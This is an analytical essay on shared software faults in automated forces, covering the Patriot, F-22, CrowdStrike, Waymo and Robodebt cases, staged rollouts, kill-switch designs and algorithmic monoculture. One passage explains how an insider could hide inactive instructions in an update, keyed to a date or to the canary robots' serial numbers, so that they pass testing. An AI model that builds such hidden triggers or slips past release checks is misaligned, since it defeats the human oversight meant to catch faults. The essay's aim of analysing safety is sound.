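On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery that should have tried to intercept it never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, traces the failure to a timing error. The battery's computer counted tenths of a second and converted the count with limited precision, so its measure of time drifted by about one second every twelve days.

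That small drift mattered because a Scud travels at about five times the speed of sound. To confirm and track a missile, the radar searched again in the part of the sky where the computer predicted it would be. After 8 hours of continuous running, the prediction was off by about 55 metres. After 20 hours it was off by 137 metres, enough that the radar could miss the missile. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its prediction was off by 687 metres.

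Six batteries defended Dhahran, and the flaw became serious only in a battery that ran for a long time without a restart. Identical machines may therefore not fail together if they have been running for different lengths of time. A force would lose this protection if a ruler switched it on for a single large operation and never restarted it.

The Patriot correction arrived too late to save the soldiers at Dhahran. The US Army received Israeli data showing the clock drift on 11 February and released corrected software on the 16th, but the software reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. In the meantime, a restart of 60 to 90 seconds would have reset the clock. The Army warned users on 21 February about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. CrowdStrike's faulty file spread too fast for anyone to catch the error. Slowing down all updates would reduce that danger,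 but it would also delay urgent corrections like the Patriot's.

The other case involved the F-22, then the newest American fighter jet. In February 2007, a group left Hawaii for Japan on the jet's first overseas deployment. Time reported that their satellite navigation and communications began to fail about a third of the way across the Pacific. Several pilots tried restarting their systems without success, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007), and the jets followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Lockheed Martin, the maker, had a software fix within 48 hours.

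Most accounts say the failure occurred because the software could not handle the international date line. The US Air Force would not confirm this to FlightGlobal, and Johnson's Air Force article, *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, mentions only a software issue in the navigation system. Accounts of the number of jets range from six to twelve. The Air Force planned to correct about 87, so most of the fleet probably had the same flaw and avoided trouble because it was flying elsewhere. The pilots could still fly by following another aircraft. A drone with the same fault might have needed a backup designed in advance.

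### Fleet failures later in 2026

In June 2026, after the Wuhan stoppage, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 American robotaxis because several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). This was a misdirected failure, because the cars kept moving where they should have stopped. The recalled cars shared the risk, but each could fail this way only when it reached a closed ramp, so the incidents occurred separately.

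In July, Waymo cars caught in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of battery power and blocked roads for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A patrol robot stuck in a dense crowd could also run out of power, even if its software had no fault. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept meeting situations nobody had prepared them for.

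The table covers the cases with enough detail to compare. Among them, the two shootings by Patriot batteries in 2003 are the clearest examples of a weapon firing at the wrong target.

| Case | Trigger | Share affected | Direction | Time to stop the fault | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Over 100 hours without a restart | One of six batteries at Dhahran | Stopping | 15 days from the Israeli data to the arrival of the fix | 60 to 90 seconds by restarting, if the crew had known |
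| Patriot, 2003 | A friendly jet in one case, a false radar track in the other | Two shootings, with 60 batteries deployed | Misdirected | Crews intervened after each shooting | The Army later corrected the systems and training |
| F-22, 2007 | Probably the date line | Six to twelve jets out of about 87 | Stopping, for navigation and communications | Restarts failed in flight | Software fix within 48 hours |
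| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty data file | 8.5 million computers, under 1% of all Windows machines | Stopping | 78 minutes to withdraw the file | Hours for many, ten days for about 99% |
| Apollo Go, 2026 | Unconfirmed, perhaps a lost server connection | At least 100 cars in Wuhan | Stopping | Unclear | Nearly two hours for some passengers |
| Waymo recall, 2026 | Closed ramps near construction sites | Nearly 4,000 cars at risk, several incidents | Misdirected | Recall after several incidents | Unclear |

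A failure that stops a machine can still kill people, as at Dhahran. But in every case here where one event affected many machines within a short time, the machines stopped. In the cases where machines took misdirected action, each machine was triggered separately.

This sample is small and skewed towards failures in which machines stop. Operating systems halt when their core reads invalid memory, because continuing could do more damage, and robotaxi companies have good reason to make a car stop when its software can't handle a situation. Stopped cars blocking a road are also easier to notice than a subtle mistake repeated across many machines, which may look like a series of separate accidents. Since no fully automated force exists yet, the lack of a massacre in these records is weak evidence that one is unlikely.

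### Scharre's argument about weapons that fail together

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the best-developed case for taking seriously the risk that many machines will attack the wrong targets at once. Scharre, a defence analyst, defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the weapon's armament, speed of attack, ammunition and range, and on how long the correction takes. He argues that armed forces should add up the damage potential of all identical weapons in use, because they share flaws.

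He compares weapons that could use the same sensor to attack enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target a person has chosen. If its sensor mistakes a civilian object for a radar, the crew can decline to fire another. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, searches a wide area for over two and a half hours but can destroy only one target. A hypothetical drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles. The same error thus does more harm as a weapon operates more independently and carries more ammunition.

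Soldiers also make terrible mistakes, Scharre notes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. When machines share a mistake, he calls the possible result "mass fratricide", because his main concern is weapons that turn on their own side. The reasoning applies equally to civilians, and he lists civilian casualties among the risks.

His strongest evidence is the Patriot's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The system that identifies friendly aircraft failed to prevent the error, and the operator approved the shot, which killed both crew members. In April, another false identification led an operator to switch a battery to its ready state without realising it would then fire automatically. Its missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements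 in that campaign.

People were involved in both shootings, so a human operator doesn't guarantee that a weapon won't fire on the wrong target. But Scharre argues that the operators could stop the battery before it shot down more aircraft, and that a Patriot without human supervision would probably have repeated the Tornado error. This seems right, given that another battery locked onto an American F-16 the next day and that Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. However, repeating the error would have led to a series of shootings as aircraft came within range, not necessarily a simultaneous attack by all 60 batteries.

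In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), defence analyst Branko Ruzic writes that the Tornado failure lay in one battery's identification system, whereas a similar failure today would occur in every unit that runs the same AI model. In his example, a model labels a convoy of allied soldiers in unmarked vehicles as hostile with 92% confidence.

The contrast with 2003 is overdrawn. According to the military review that Scharre quotes, the Patriot's identification system was already known from many exercises to perform poorly, so the weakness was not confined to one battery. Ruzic's convoy is also hypothetical, and other units would repeat the mistake only if they met similar vehicles. His argument is more persuasive when units share information as well as a model, because one wrong label could then reach all of them.

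### How a bug could cause simultaneous violence

The faulty CrowdStrike file described what the sensor should treat as an attack, and the sensor can block suspicious activity as well as report it. If all 21 inputs had been present but the criterion had matched harmless programs, millions of computers might have kept running while blocking legitimate work. CrowdStrike lists a surge of false alarms among the problems a staged release should catch. In an automated force, the equivalent file would describe a suspect or a dangerous weapon.

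An update that gives robots the wrong description of a suspect may be easier to repair than one that crashes them, because the robots stay online and can receive a corrected file. But the error may take longer to notice, because the robots keep reporting arrests that appear successful, whereas crashed robots stop reporting.

For a bug to cause violence by many machines at once, several conditions would have to hold together:

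1. The bug leaves the machines able to move and use their weapons. It affects how they identify people or what orders they accept.
2. Something exposes the bug in many places at nearly the same time. Besides an update or a date, this could be a protest held in every city on the same day.
3. The machines are armed, close to people, and free to use force without a person's approval of each act.
4. When information is missing or doubtful, the machines use force instead of holding back.
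5. The harm happens faster than people can recognise it and stop the machines.

The fourth condition can turn a stopping failure in one part of a system into a misdirected failure of the whole. Suppose a guard robot treats anyone missing from a list of authorised people as an intruder. If the server that holds the list fails, the robot will treat everyone as an intruder. A robot that waits for positive evidence of a threat would do nothing in the same situation. The Patriot at Dhahran would fire only after finding the Scud in the predicted place, so its timing error kept it from firing.

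Machines that respond to one another could meet the second condition even if only one of them had a fault. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs contributed to a major American share index falling nearly 10% within minutes. Researchers still dispute the causes, but Scharre considers the programs' reactions to one another one likely cause. If a patrol robot falsely reported gunfire, nearby robots might treat a crowd as hostile and alert others, spreading the error in a similar way.

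The harm a shared bug could do before anyone stopped it depends heavily on how often people trigger it. Suppose 10,000 robots each pass one person a minute. In the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to withdraw its file, they would have 780,000 encounters. A bug that led to wrongful force in one encounter in a thousand would cause about 780 attacks, while one that did so in one in a million would probably cause one or none.

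## Releasing updates in stages and stopping a force that goes wrong

A faulty update does less damage if only a few machines have installed it when someone notices the fault. Many software companies therefore use a staged rollout, releasing an update to growing shares of a fleet with checks between steps. Staging would probably have caught the CrowdStrike fault within minutes, but it gives little protection against faults that have no effect until a particular day. A force also needs a halt mechanism, a way to stop an update or the machines themselves once they start doing harm.

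### The steps of a staged rollout

CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024) is a guide for software makers from two American agencies and Australia's cyber security centre. Applied to a force of patrol robots, its advice would work roughly like this:

1. Developers test the update in conditions close to those on the street. They also try to make the release process itself fail, to find its weak points.
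2. The maker's own staff use the update on their machines.
3. The operators install it on a canary group, the small first group of machines that receives an update so that faults show there first. The name comes from the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas.
4. The operators wait, because some faults take hours or days to appear.
5. During the wait they watch health signals, such as crashes, lost connections and how often the robots use force. They have already decided what error rate is acceptable.
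6. If the signals stay normal, the operators release the update to more machines and watch each larger group in the same way.
7. If errors exceed the limit, an automatic breaker stops the release without waiting for a person to decide.
8. The machines return to the previous version, and the operators check that the return worked.

The agencies let makers decide how large each group is and how long each wait lasts. They also advise makers to treat near misses as real incidents. For an armed robot, a near miss might be aiming at a bystander without firing.

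### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

Before July 2024, CrowdStrike released new attack descriptions and other content updates 10 to 12 times a day, according to TechTarget. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases. Its *Executive Summary* (2024) also lists a direct repair, a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list of inputs. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that by summer 2025 the sensor could detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into a safe mode. Customers could also set separate update schedules for test computers and critical machines, or stay on one version of the content.

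Microsoft changed its rules to require security firms in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). The company also announced a way to send repairs to computers that cannot start.

In November 2026 Microsoft released a platform that lets security products run outside the Windows kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* gives early 2027 as the date for CrowdStrike's Falcon to adopt it. But a CrowdStrike executive describes the platform as an addition to Falcon's kernel-level protection, so some of the danger of running in the kernel will probably remain.

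Vehicle rules concentrate on checking updates and recovering from failed ones. UN Regulation 156 covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that can receive software updates. The manufacturer must confirm that an update is compatible with the intended vehicles, record what it changes, test it and protect it from tampering. If a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, and have enough power left to do so.

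The regulation does not require a staged rollout, so a manufacturer could comply and still send an update to every car on the same night. The recovery rule also covers only updates that fail to install properly, not one that installs correctly and makes every car misread a road sign. The regulation probably would not cover patrol robots, since they belong to none of its vehicle categories.

### How much a canary group can show

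Suppose m machines run an update for t hours, and each causes harmful incidents at a constant rate of k per hour, independently of the others. The expected number of incidents is kmt, and the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − exp(−kmt)

A canary group of 100 robots watched for 24 hours provides 2,400 robot-hours of experience. If the incident rate k is 0.001 per robot-hour, the chance of seeing at least one incident in that time is 91%. If k is 0.0001, the chance is only 21%, even though a force of 10,000 robots would have about one incident every hour at that rate.

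A trial without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The chance of seeing no incidents falls to 5% when kmt is about 3, so a trial without any gives a 95% upper bound on k of 3/2,400, or 0.00125. That would still allow about 12 incidents an hour in a force of 10,000. To lower the bound to one an hour across the force, the 100 robots would have to run for 300 hours without an incident, and to lower it to one a day, they would need 300 days. If all 10,000 robots took part, reaching the one-a-day bound would still take three days, and staging would protect no one because the whole force would already have the update.

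The same formula applies to the robots that each pass one person a minute. If a bug leads to wrongful force in one encounter in a thousand, 100 robots would wrongly attack about six people an hour, and the operators would probably see the first attack within minutes. If the bug does so in one encounter in a million, a day's trial with the same 100 robots has a 13% chance of revealing it. Once the full force had the update, it would wrongly attack about 14 people a day.

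Staging does most to limit the harm between the first incident and the halt. If k is 0.001 and the operators take 78 minutes to react, as CrowdStrike did, the full force would cause about 13 more incidents in that time, while the canary group would probably cause none.

These figures assume that the operators recognise every incident. If they notice only half, the 91% chance falls to 70%. The figures also assume that the old software caused no incidents, so a single one is enough to halt the update. Suppose the old software leads to an average of two complaints of wrongful force per 2,400 robot-hours, and the new software to four. A breaker set to trip at five complaints would catch the worse software only 37% of the time. A limit of three would catch it 76% of the time, but would also halt about a third of updates that made nothing worse. Operators under pressure to release updates might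 well prefer the higher limit.

### Faults that staging misses

Adding robots to the canary group helps catch a flaw when each robot-hour brings a separate chance of failure, but not when the trigger reaches every robot on the same day. If a mass protest happens once every two years, a 24-hour trial has about a 1 in 730 chance of including one, whether the group has 100 robots or 5,000.

A Microsoft outage shows that such a fault can stay hidden for months. On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other services failed worldwide. Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, reports that the cause was a bug in a change that Microsoft began rolling out in July. The change had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, until heavier traffic coincided with reduced server capacity. At the worst point, over 80% of the servers in an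 important network gateway stopped responding. Microsoft's laboratory tests had missed the bug because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), safeguards meant to contain such a failure also failed, and the outage lasted nearly 24 hours.

Operators can deliberately create some triggers by setting the clocks of a few robots weeks ahead, leaving others running for months without a restart, and staging a mock demonstration in front of the canary group. Setting clocks ahead would be an easy way to find an error in handling 29 February. A mock demonstration is less reliable, because a few hundred paid volunteers on a training ground will not behave like a frightened crowd of 200,000.

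Data changes can bypass staged release, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. CISA, FBI and ACSC want configuration changes to go through the same phases as code, and UN Regulation 156 counts them as software updates. An automated force would struggle to do this because its watchlists, maps of closed streets and descriptions of weapons might change hourly. At CrowdStrike's old rate of 10 to 12 content updates a day, giving each a 24-hour trial would mean about a dozen trials running at once. If a robot then detained the wrong person, the operators might not know which change was responsible.

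Orders are even harder to release in stages. A ruler who wants a square cleared tonight will not try the order on 100 robots and wait until tomorrow. If the order names the wrong square, every robot that receives it will go there.

A hostile programmer can also design an update to pass the trial. Its hidden instructions could stay inactive until a set date or signal, so watching the canary group for longer would catch them only by luck. If the same robots always served as the canary group, the instructions could check each robot's serial number and stay inactive on those machines. Choosing a new group at random each time would prevent this, but it would not stop instructions triggered by a date or signal.

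Protecting updates from tampering, as UN Regulation 156 requires, helps against outsiders but not against someone whose job is to write the software. Reviewers would have to examine the code to find instructions hidden by such a person. Examining an AI model is much harder, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of learned numbers that nobody can read line by line.

### Slow releases and urgent fixes

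While a security fix is released in stages, the machines that don't have it yet stay vulnerable. Attackers can study what the fix changes to find the flaw, as CISA, FBI and ACSC warn, though for military software they would first have to obtain the fix, perhaps from a captured robot or an insider. Suppose the operators send a fix to 1% of 10,000 robots on the first day, then bring the total to 10%, 50% and 100% at daily intervals. If an attacker has a working exploit two days after the release begins, 5,000 robots will be open to attack throughout the third day. Sending the fix to every robot at once would remove the flaw sooner, but a mistake in the fix would then affect the whole force.

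The agencies recommend varying the speed of release according to urgency and the risk that customers will accept. They discourage customers from staying on old versions to avoid bugs, since those versions may lack important security fixes. CrowdStrike now lets customers stay on one version of its content, which reduces their exposure to new bugs but increases the risk that they will miss a security fix.

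Operators can sometimes shorten the trial by watching more robots at once. A thousand robots watched for 2.4 hours provide the same 2,400 robot-hours as a hundred watched for a day, so the formula gives the same chance of seeing an incident. This fails for faults that take time to develop. The Patriot's clock error, for example, became serious only after about 20 hours of continuous running, so a trial of 2.4 hours would have missed it however many batteries took part. Operators can also switch off the vulnerable function until the fix has passed its trial. This works for a function the robots can do without, such as accepting spoken commands, but not for the system that authenticates orders.

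Any emergency route for updates also creates a weakness, because a person who can label an update urgent can skip some of the checks. An official in a hurry might do this as readily as an attacker.

AI may be making urgent fixes more common. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) connects several failures in November 2026 with AI finding bugs faster. *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) asks whether faster software changes caused that month's failures at Microsoft, Apple, the US aviation authority and elsewhere. The Microsoft outage is weak evidence that they did, since the faulty change was more than three months old.

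### Ways to stop the machines themselves

Stopping an update does not stop robots that have already installed it. The operators also need to halt those robots and decide what a halted robot does. UN Regulation 156 defines a safe state as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". Standing still usually qualifies for a parked car, but not for a robot that is gripping someone's arm or blocking a fire exit. A halted robot should let go, lower its weapon and move out of the way, and a drone needs somewhere to land.

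The table compares four possible designs.

| Design | How it works | Whom it mainly protects | When stopping harms people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on lost contact | The robot stops if it receives nothing from its server for a set time | Civilians near robots that nobody can correct | A network failure stops robots during a rescue or a violent attack |
| Expiring authorization | The robot may use force only until a signed permission runs out | Civilians, and an owner whose robots have been stolen | Permissions run out during an emergency because the issuing office is offline |
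| Local human cut-off | Someone nearby presses a switch or sends a short-range signal | The people closest to the robot | An attacker stops a robot that is protecting someone |
| Central command | Headquarters sends a stop order to all or part of the force | Everyone exposed to a fault across the fleet | A mistaken or forged order removes protection everywhere at once |

A robot that stops when it loses contact with headquarters is easy to disable, because an opponent only has to jam its radio. This supports the argument that shared flaws are a check on tyranny, but a ruler can respond by having robots continue following their last orders when they lose contact. Jamming would then do less to stop the force, and it would also prevent headquarters from correcting a robot that was attacking the wrong people.

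With expiring authorization, robots can keep operating through short breaks in contact. Suppose each permission lasts 12 hours and renewal times are spread evenly over the day. If the issuing office fails for three hours, about a quarter of the robots will lose their permission. If all the permissions run out at midnight, the same failure could disarm the whole force or none of it, depending on when it happens. Shorter permissions limit how long a runaway robot can use force, but they make the robots more sensitive to outages. With one-hour permissions, the same three-hour failure would disarm every robot. A clock fault could also disarm robots early or leave them armed too long.

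A local cut-off switch does not need a network, and the person using it can see what the robot is doing. But it usually stops only one robot or a small group, and an automated force has few officers nearby to use it. If any passer-by can use the switch, so can protesters and robbers. If only officers with a key can use it, the ruler again depends on people who might refuse an order, in this case by switching off the machines. A ruler who bought robots to avoid such refusals would probably leave the switch out.

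Central command is the fastest way to stop a fault across the fleet once someone has recognised it. It can also stop only the robots with the new software, or disable weapons while leaving the robots able to move. However, the stop order must pass through the same network and servers as every other order. It may not arrive if those have failed, and an attacker who controls them can block it or send a false one.

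These designs are of little use if the fault also disables the part that carries out a stop command. The cut-off should therefore run on separate, very simple hardware that can remove power from the weapon whatever the main software is doing. Updates to the main software should not be able to change this hardware. It can still act only on a stop that somebody has ordered or a limit that somebody has set.

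### Feedback from the people who use the software

Health signals show only the problems that someone thought to measure, and users often know of others. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that American armed forces have repeatedly failed to use this knowledge. In *Machine Failing*, he blames a development process in which contractors set the requirements early and hear from users mainly at the end, when changes are hard and expensive.

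Two older theories focus more on what happens after a system enters service. Normal accidents theory treats some accidents as unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Research on high-reliability organisations holds that experienced crews with a strong safety culture can manage the danger. Ding thinks both neglect mistakes that designers made years earlier.

One of his cases is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how the altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued in the 1970s for adding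 this information. He recalls that the Navy responded to the written requirements with a single meeting of a few hours.

Ding found a similar problem on the USS John S. McCain, a destroyer that collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. Operators had regularly disabled its touch-screen steering to avoid turning the rudder by accident. After the collision, the Navy surveyed crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Eric Lofgren, a specialist in military purchasing whom Ding quotes, thought the Navy should have tried the system on smaller ships first and improved it with continuous feedback. That would have been a staged rollout, with the crews' opinions serving as a health signal.

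Feedback can also help with triggers that developers do not expect. Ding writes that specialists gave the Patriot's timing fix low priority before the Dhahran attack because they doubted that soldiers would run a battery for so long without restarting it. Better contact with the soldiers might have corrected their assumption.

His positive example is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the US Air Force used planning software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The software had problems as the number of flights grew. Within 12 hours the developers had made several fixes, which they tested in a separate environment while liaison officers told them what users needed.

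The evidence for Ding's theory is suggestive, but it comes from four American cases, each with several causes. The McCain's watch crew, for instance, were badly fatigued and poorly trained on the system. Kessel Run's success covers one mission, and Ding acknowledges that a failure there would have had different consequences from a mistake by a missile battery. Still, the cases make it plausible that a force with few human users would learn of its mistakes later. A police officer who keeps stopping the wrong people can tell a supervisor that the description is useless, but a robot would do so only if someone had designed it to.

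If an automated force stopped people by mistake, those people would know. The CISA, FBI and ACSC list customer reports and social media among the ways to find a fault. A government that censors social media and punishes people for complaining about the police would lose much of that information, even if its engineers wanted it.

### Whose harm counts as a fault

Staged updates can also serve a ruler who wants reliable robots but cares little about the people they hurt. For its Defender security software, Microsoft suggests updating lower-valued assets first and higher-valued ones later. This is sensible for office computers, but if the first armed robots to get an update malfunction, they can hurt the people around them. A ruler could test new software in a province that already opposes the government and send it to the capital only after the faults are fixed.

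CrowdStrike's customers can choose whether to be among the first to receive content updates, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). Residents of a district where a security force tests new software on its armed robots would not have that choice.

The ruler also decides which health signals can stop a release. Suppose an update halves the number of robots that break down but doubles the number of wrongful detentions at opposition rallies. If the operators count only breakdowns, the update will pass every stage, even if nobody planned the extra detentions. They might also set the breaker to trip at the first wrongful detention of a party official. The breaker would then stop the next faulty update within minutes if it affected officials, but let it reach the whole force if it affected only students.

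## One wrong rule applied to everyone

Software can harm many people while working as its makers intended. If its rule, threshold or data is wrong, every machine may behave normally during a staged rollout, and the error lasts until somebody challenges the rule. Governments have made mistakes of this kind with welfare debts and travel permits. Using several different systems is not always safer. If a flag from any one of them is enough for an arrest, a country with ten flawed systems may wrongly arrest far more people than a country with one.

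### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme the Australian government introduced in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

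Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so this person appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. The method is reliable only for people whose income stays the same all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that other welfare rules encouraged recipients to take irregular casual work, for which averaging is least reliable.

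The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a Senate inquiry report. Information Age puts the number of people at 526,000, counting everyone who received a debt notice.

People could sometimes get their own debts corrected, but this did not change the rule. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued. The letters did not explain how the debt had arisen, and for some periods they had no phone number. The department also hired short-term staff who lacked the expertise to answer people's inquiries.

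Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government still kept the method until November 2019. A royal commission later called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement, which includes A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts it had wrongly raised.

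In the United States, Michigan's automated system MiDAS wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Michigan and Australia both had independent courts and a free press, and Australia still took about four years to abandon its rule. People living under a ruler who controls the courts and the press would have much less chance of getting a wrong rule changed.

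### People whom every system rejects

Robodebt was a single government's rule. Hiring researchers have studied what happens when many separate organisations adopt the same software, as the districts or agencies of an automated force might. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". They showed that it can do harm even without an unexpected shock that makes all the copies fail together, which had been earlier writers' main worry.

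In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it ranked the remaining candidates itself, it might find a good one whom the algorithm had placed too low. Under fairly mild assumptions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does best by using it, even though the two would hire better people on average if both relied on their own judgement. The loss is probably limited, as *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

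That result concerns the quality of the people hired, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) considers the people rejected. The paper defines outcome homogenization as the same people receiving a negative outcome from every decision-maker they meet. It measures this by dividing the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each wrongly reject 10% of people, and their errors are independent, 1% of people would be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual share is 5%, the measure is 5.

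In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than systems trained on separate samples. Building systems on one large shared model did not always have this effect. Image classifiers adapted from such a model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch on a smaller dataset. Shared components are therefore a reason to suspect that systems will fail the same people, but someone has to measure the overlap.

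*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often commercial systems fail the same people. On one set of photographs, three companies' systems for reading facial emotions were wrong about 28%, 34% and 39% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misread just under 4% of the faces, but all three misread 15%. The same pattern appeared in all eleven datasets. Upgrades did little for the people whom every system failed. These cases made up 27% of the errors that an improved system could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct.

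Language models that screen job applicants also tend to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' choices were independent, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the later training that makes a model follow instructions. The share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, mainly because the models had become less favourable to older applicants. But post-training also made the models better at judging qualifications, so some of the added agreement was probably justified.

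### The case for a single system

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated the danger of people being shut out. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. An applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by another that uses the same ranking, because the runner-up moves to the top once the first employer has hired the winner. Using different algorithms can be just as harsh, since an applicant whom all ninety rank second will get no job if each ranks a different person first.

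This is a good reply when the number of jobs is fixed, and it is compatible with the experiment by Kim and colleagues. One applicant can attend twenty interviews but hold only one full-time job, so employers who agree on whom to interview can fill every post while leaving many people without an interview. Bommasani and colleagues had already acknowledged that some people must be rejected everywhere when there are more applicants than jobs.

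Hedden and Raghavan concede that variety would get more people hired if each employer took everyone above a fixed score, but they point out that this would require more jobs. They also say that a shared ranking would exclude more people in film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They leave criminal justice to future work.

### Why the reply does not carry over to arrests

A police force has no fixed number of arrests to make. If it flags everyone whose risk score exceeds a threshold, the total depends on the threshold and on how many systems apply one. This resembles the case that Hedden and Raghavan concede, except that here the outcome is bad for the person. Variety helps a job applicant, who needs an offer from only one of ten employers, but it can hurt a civilian, who may be safe only if none of ten police systems flags them.

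Suppose a million innocent people each pass through ten police districts, and each district's system wrongly flags 1% of them. If all ten districts use the same system and data, they flag the same 10,000 people. If the systems err independently, each person has about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of being flagged at least once, but almost nobody is flagged by all ten. The table shows how many people are wrongly arrested under three rules. In its last row, half of each system's errors come from a source that all ten share, such as a watchlist.

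| Systems in the ten districts | One flag is enough | Two must agree | All ten must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same system everywhere | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ten independent systems | about 95,600 | about 4,300 | almost certainly none |
| Ten systems with half their errors in common | about 53,900 | about 6,100 | about 5,000 |

If one flag is enough for an arrest, ten independent systems lead to nearly ten times as many wrongful arrests as ten copies of one system. If two systems must agree, the copies are worse, because they all make the same mistake and so appear to confirm it. Requiring several systems to agree therefore protects civilians only if the systems make different mistakes.

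The answer also depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Each of the ten districts flags 10,000 people, so there are 100,000 flags in all, whether they fall on the same 10,000 people ten times each or on many more people about once each. If the machines shoot anyone they flag, a person's first flag does nearly all the harm, so spreading the errors across more people is much worse. If a flag means only an hour's delay at a checkpoint, most people could put up with one, but someone stopped in every district could hardly travel at all.

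A shortage of cells can bring back something like a quota. If the country can hold only 5,000 prisoners, and the police always fill the cells, a single system may jail as many innocent people as ten different systems would. But no such limit applies to machines that fine people, bar them from trains or use weapons.

Real systems would probably be closest to the last row of the table. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) describes how a mistake can pass from one tool to the next in British criminal justice. Tools that predict risk for the courts often count a person's earlier arrests. If a faulty policing algorithm sends too many patrols to one neighbourhood, its residents may be arrested more often, and a well-designed court tool will then rate them as more dangerous. The two tools agree only because one uses the other's results.

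A government might try to get varied systems cheaply by training several on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows when this works. If a person gets a wrong result because of randomness in training, retraining can produce a model that gets it right. If the data contain nobody like that person, every model may make the same mistake. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population, and retraining on that sample would not add the missing people. A sample of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance of missing the group.

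### The calibration dilemma

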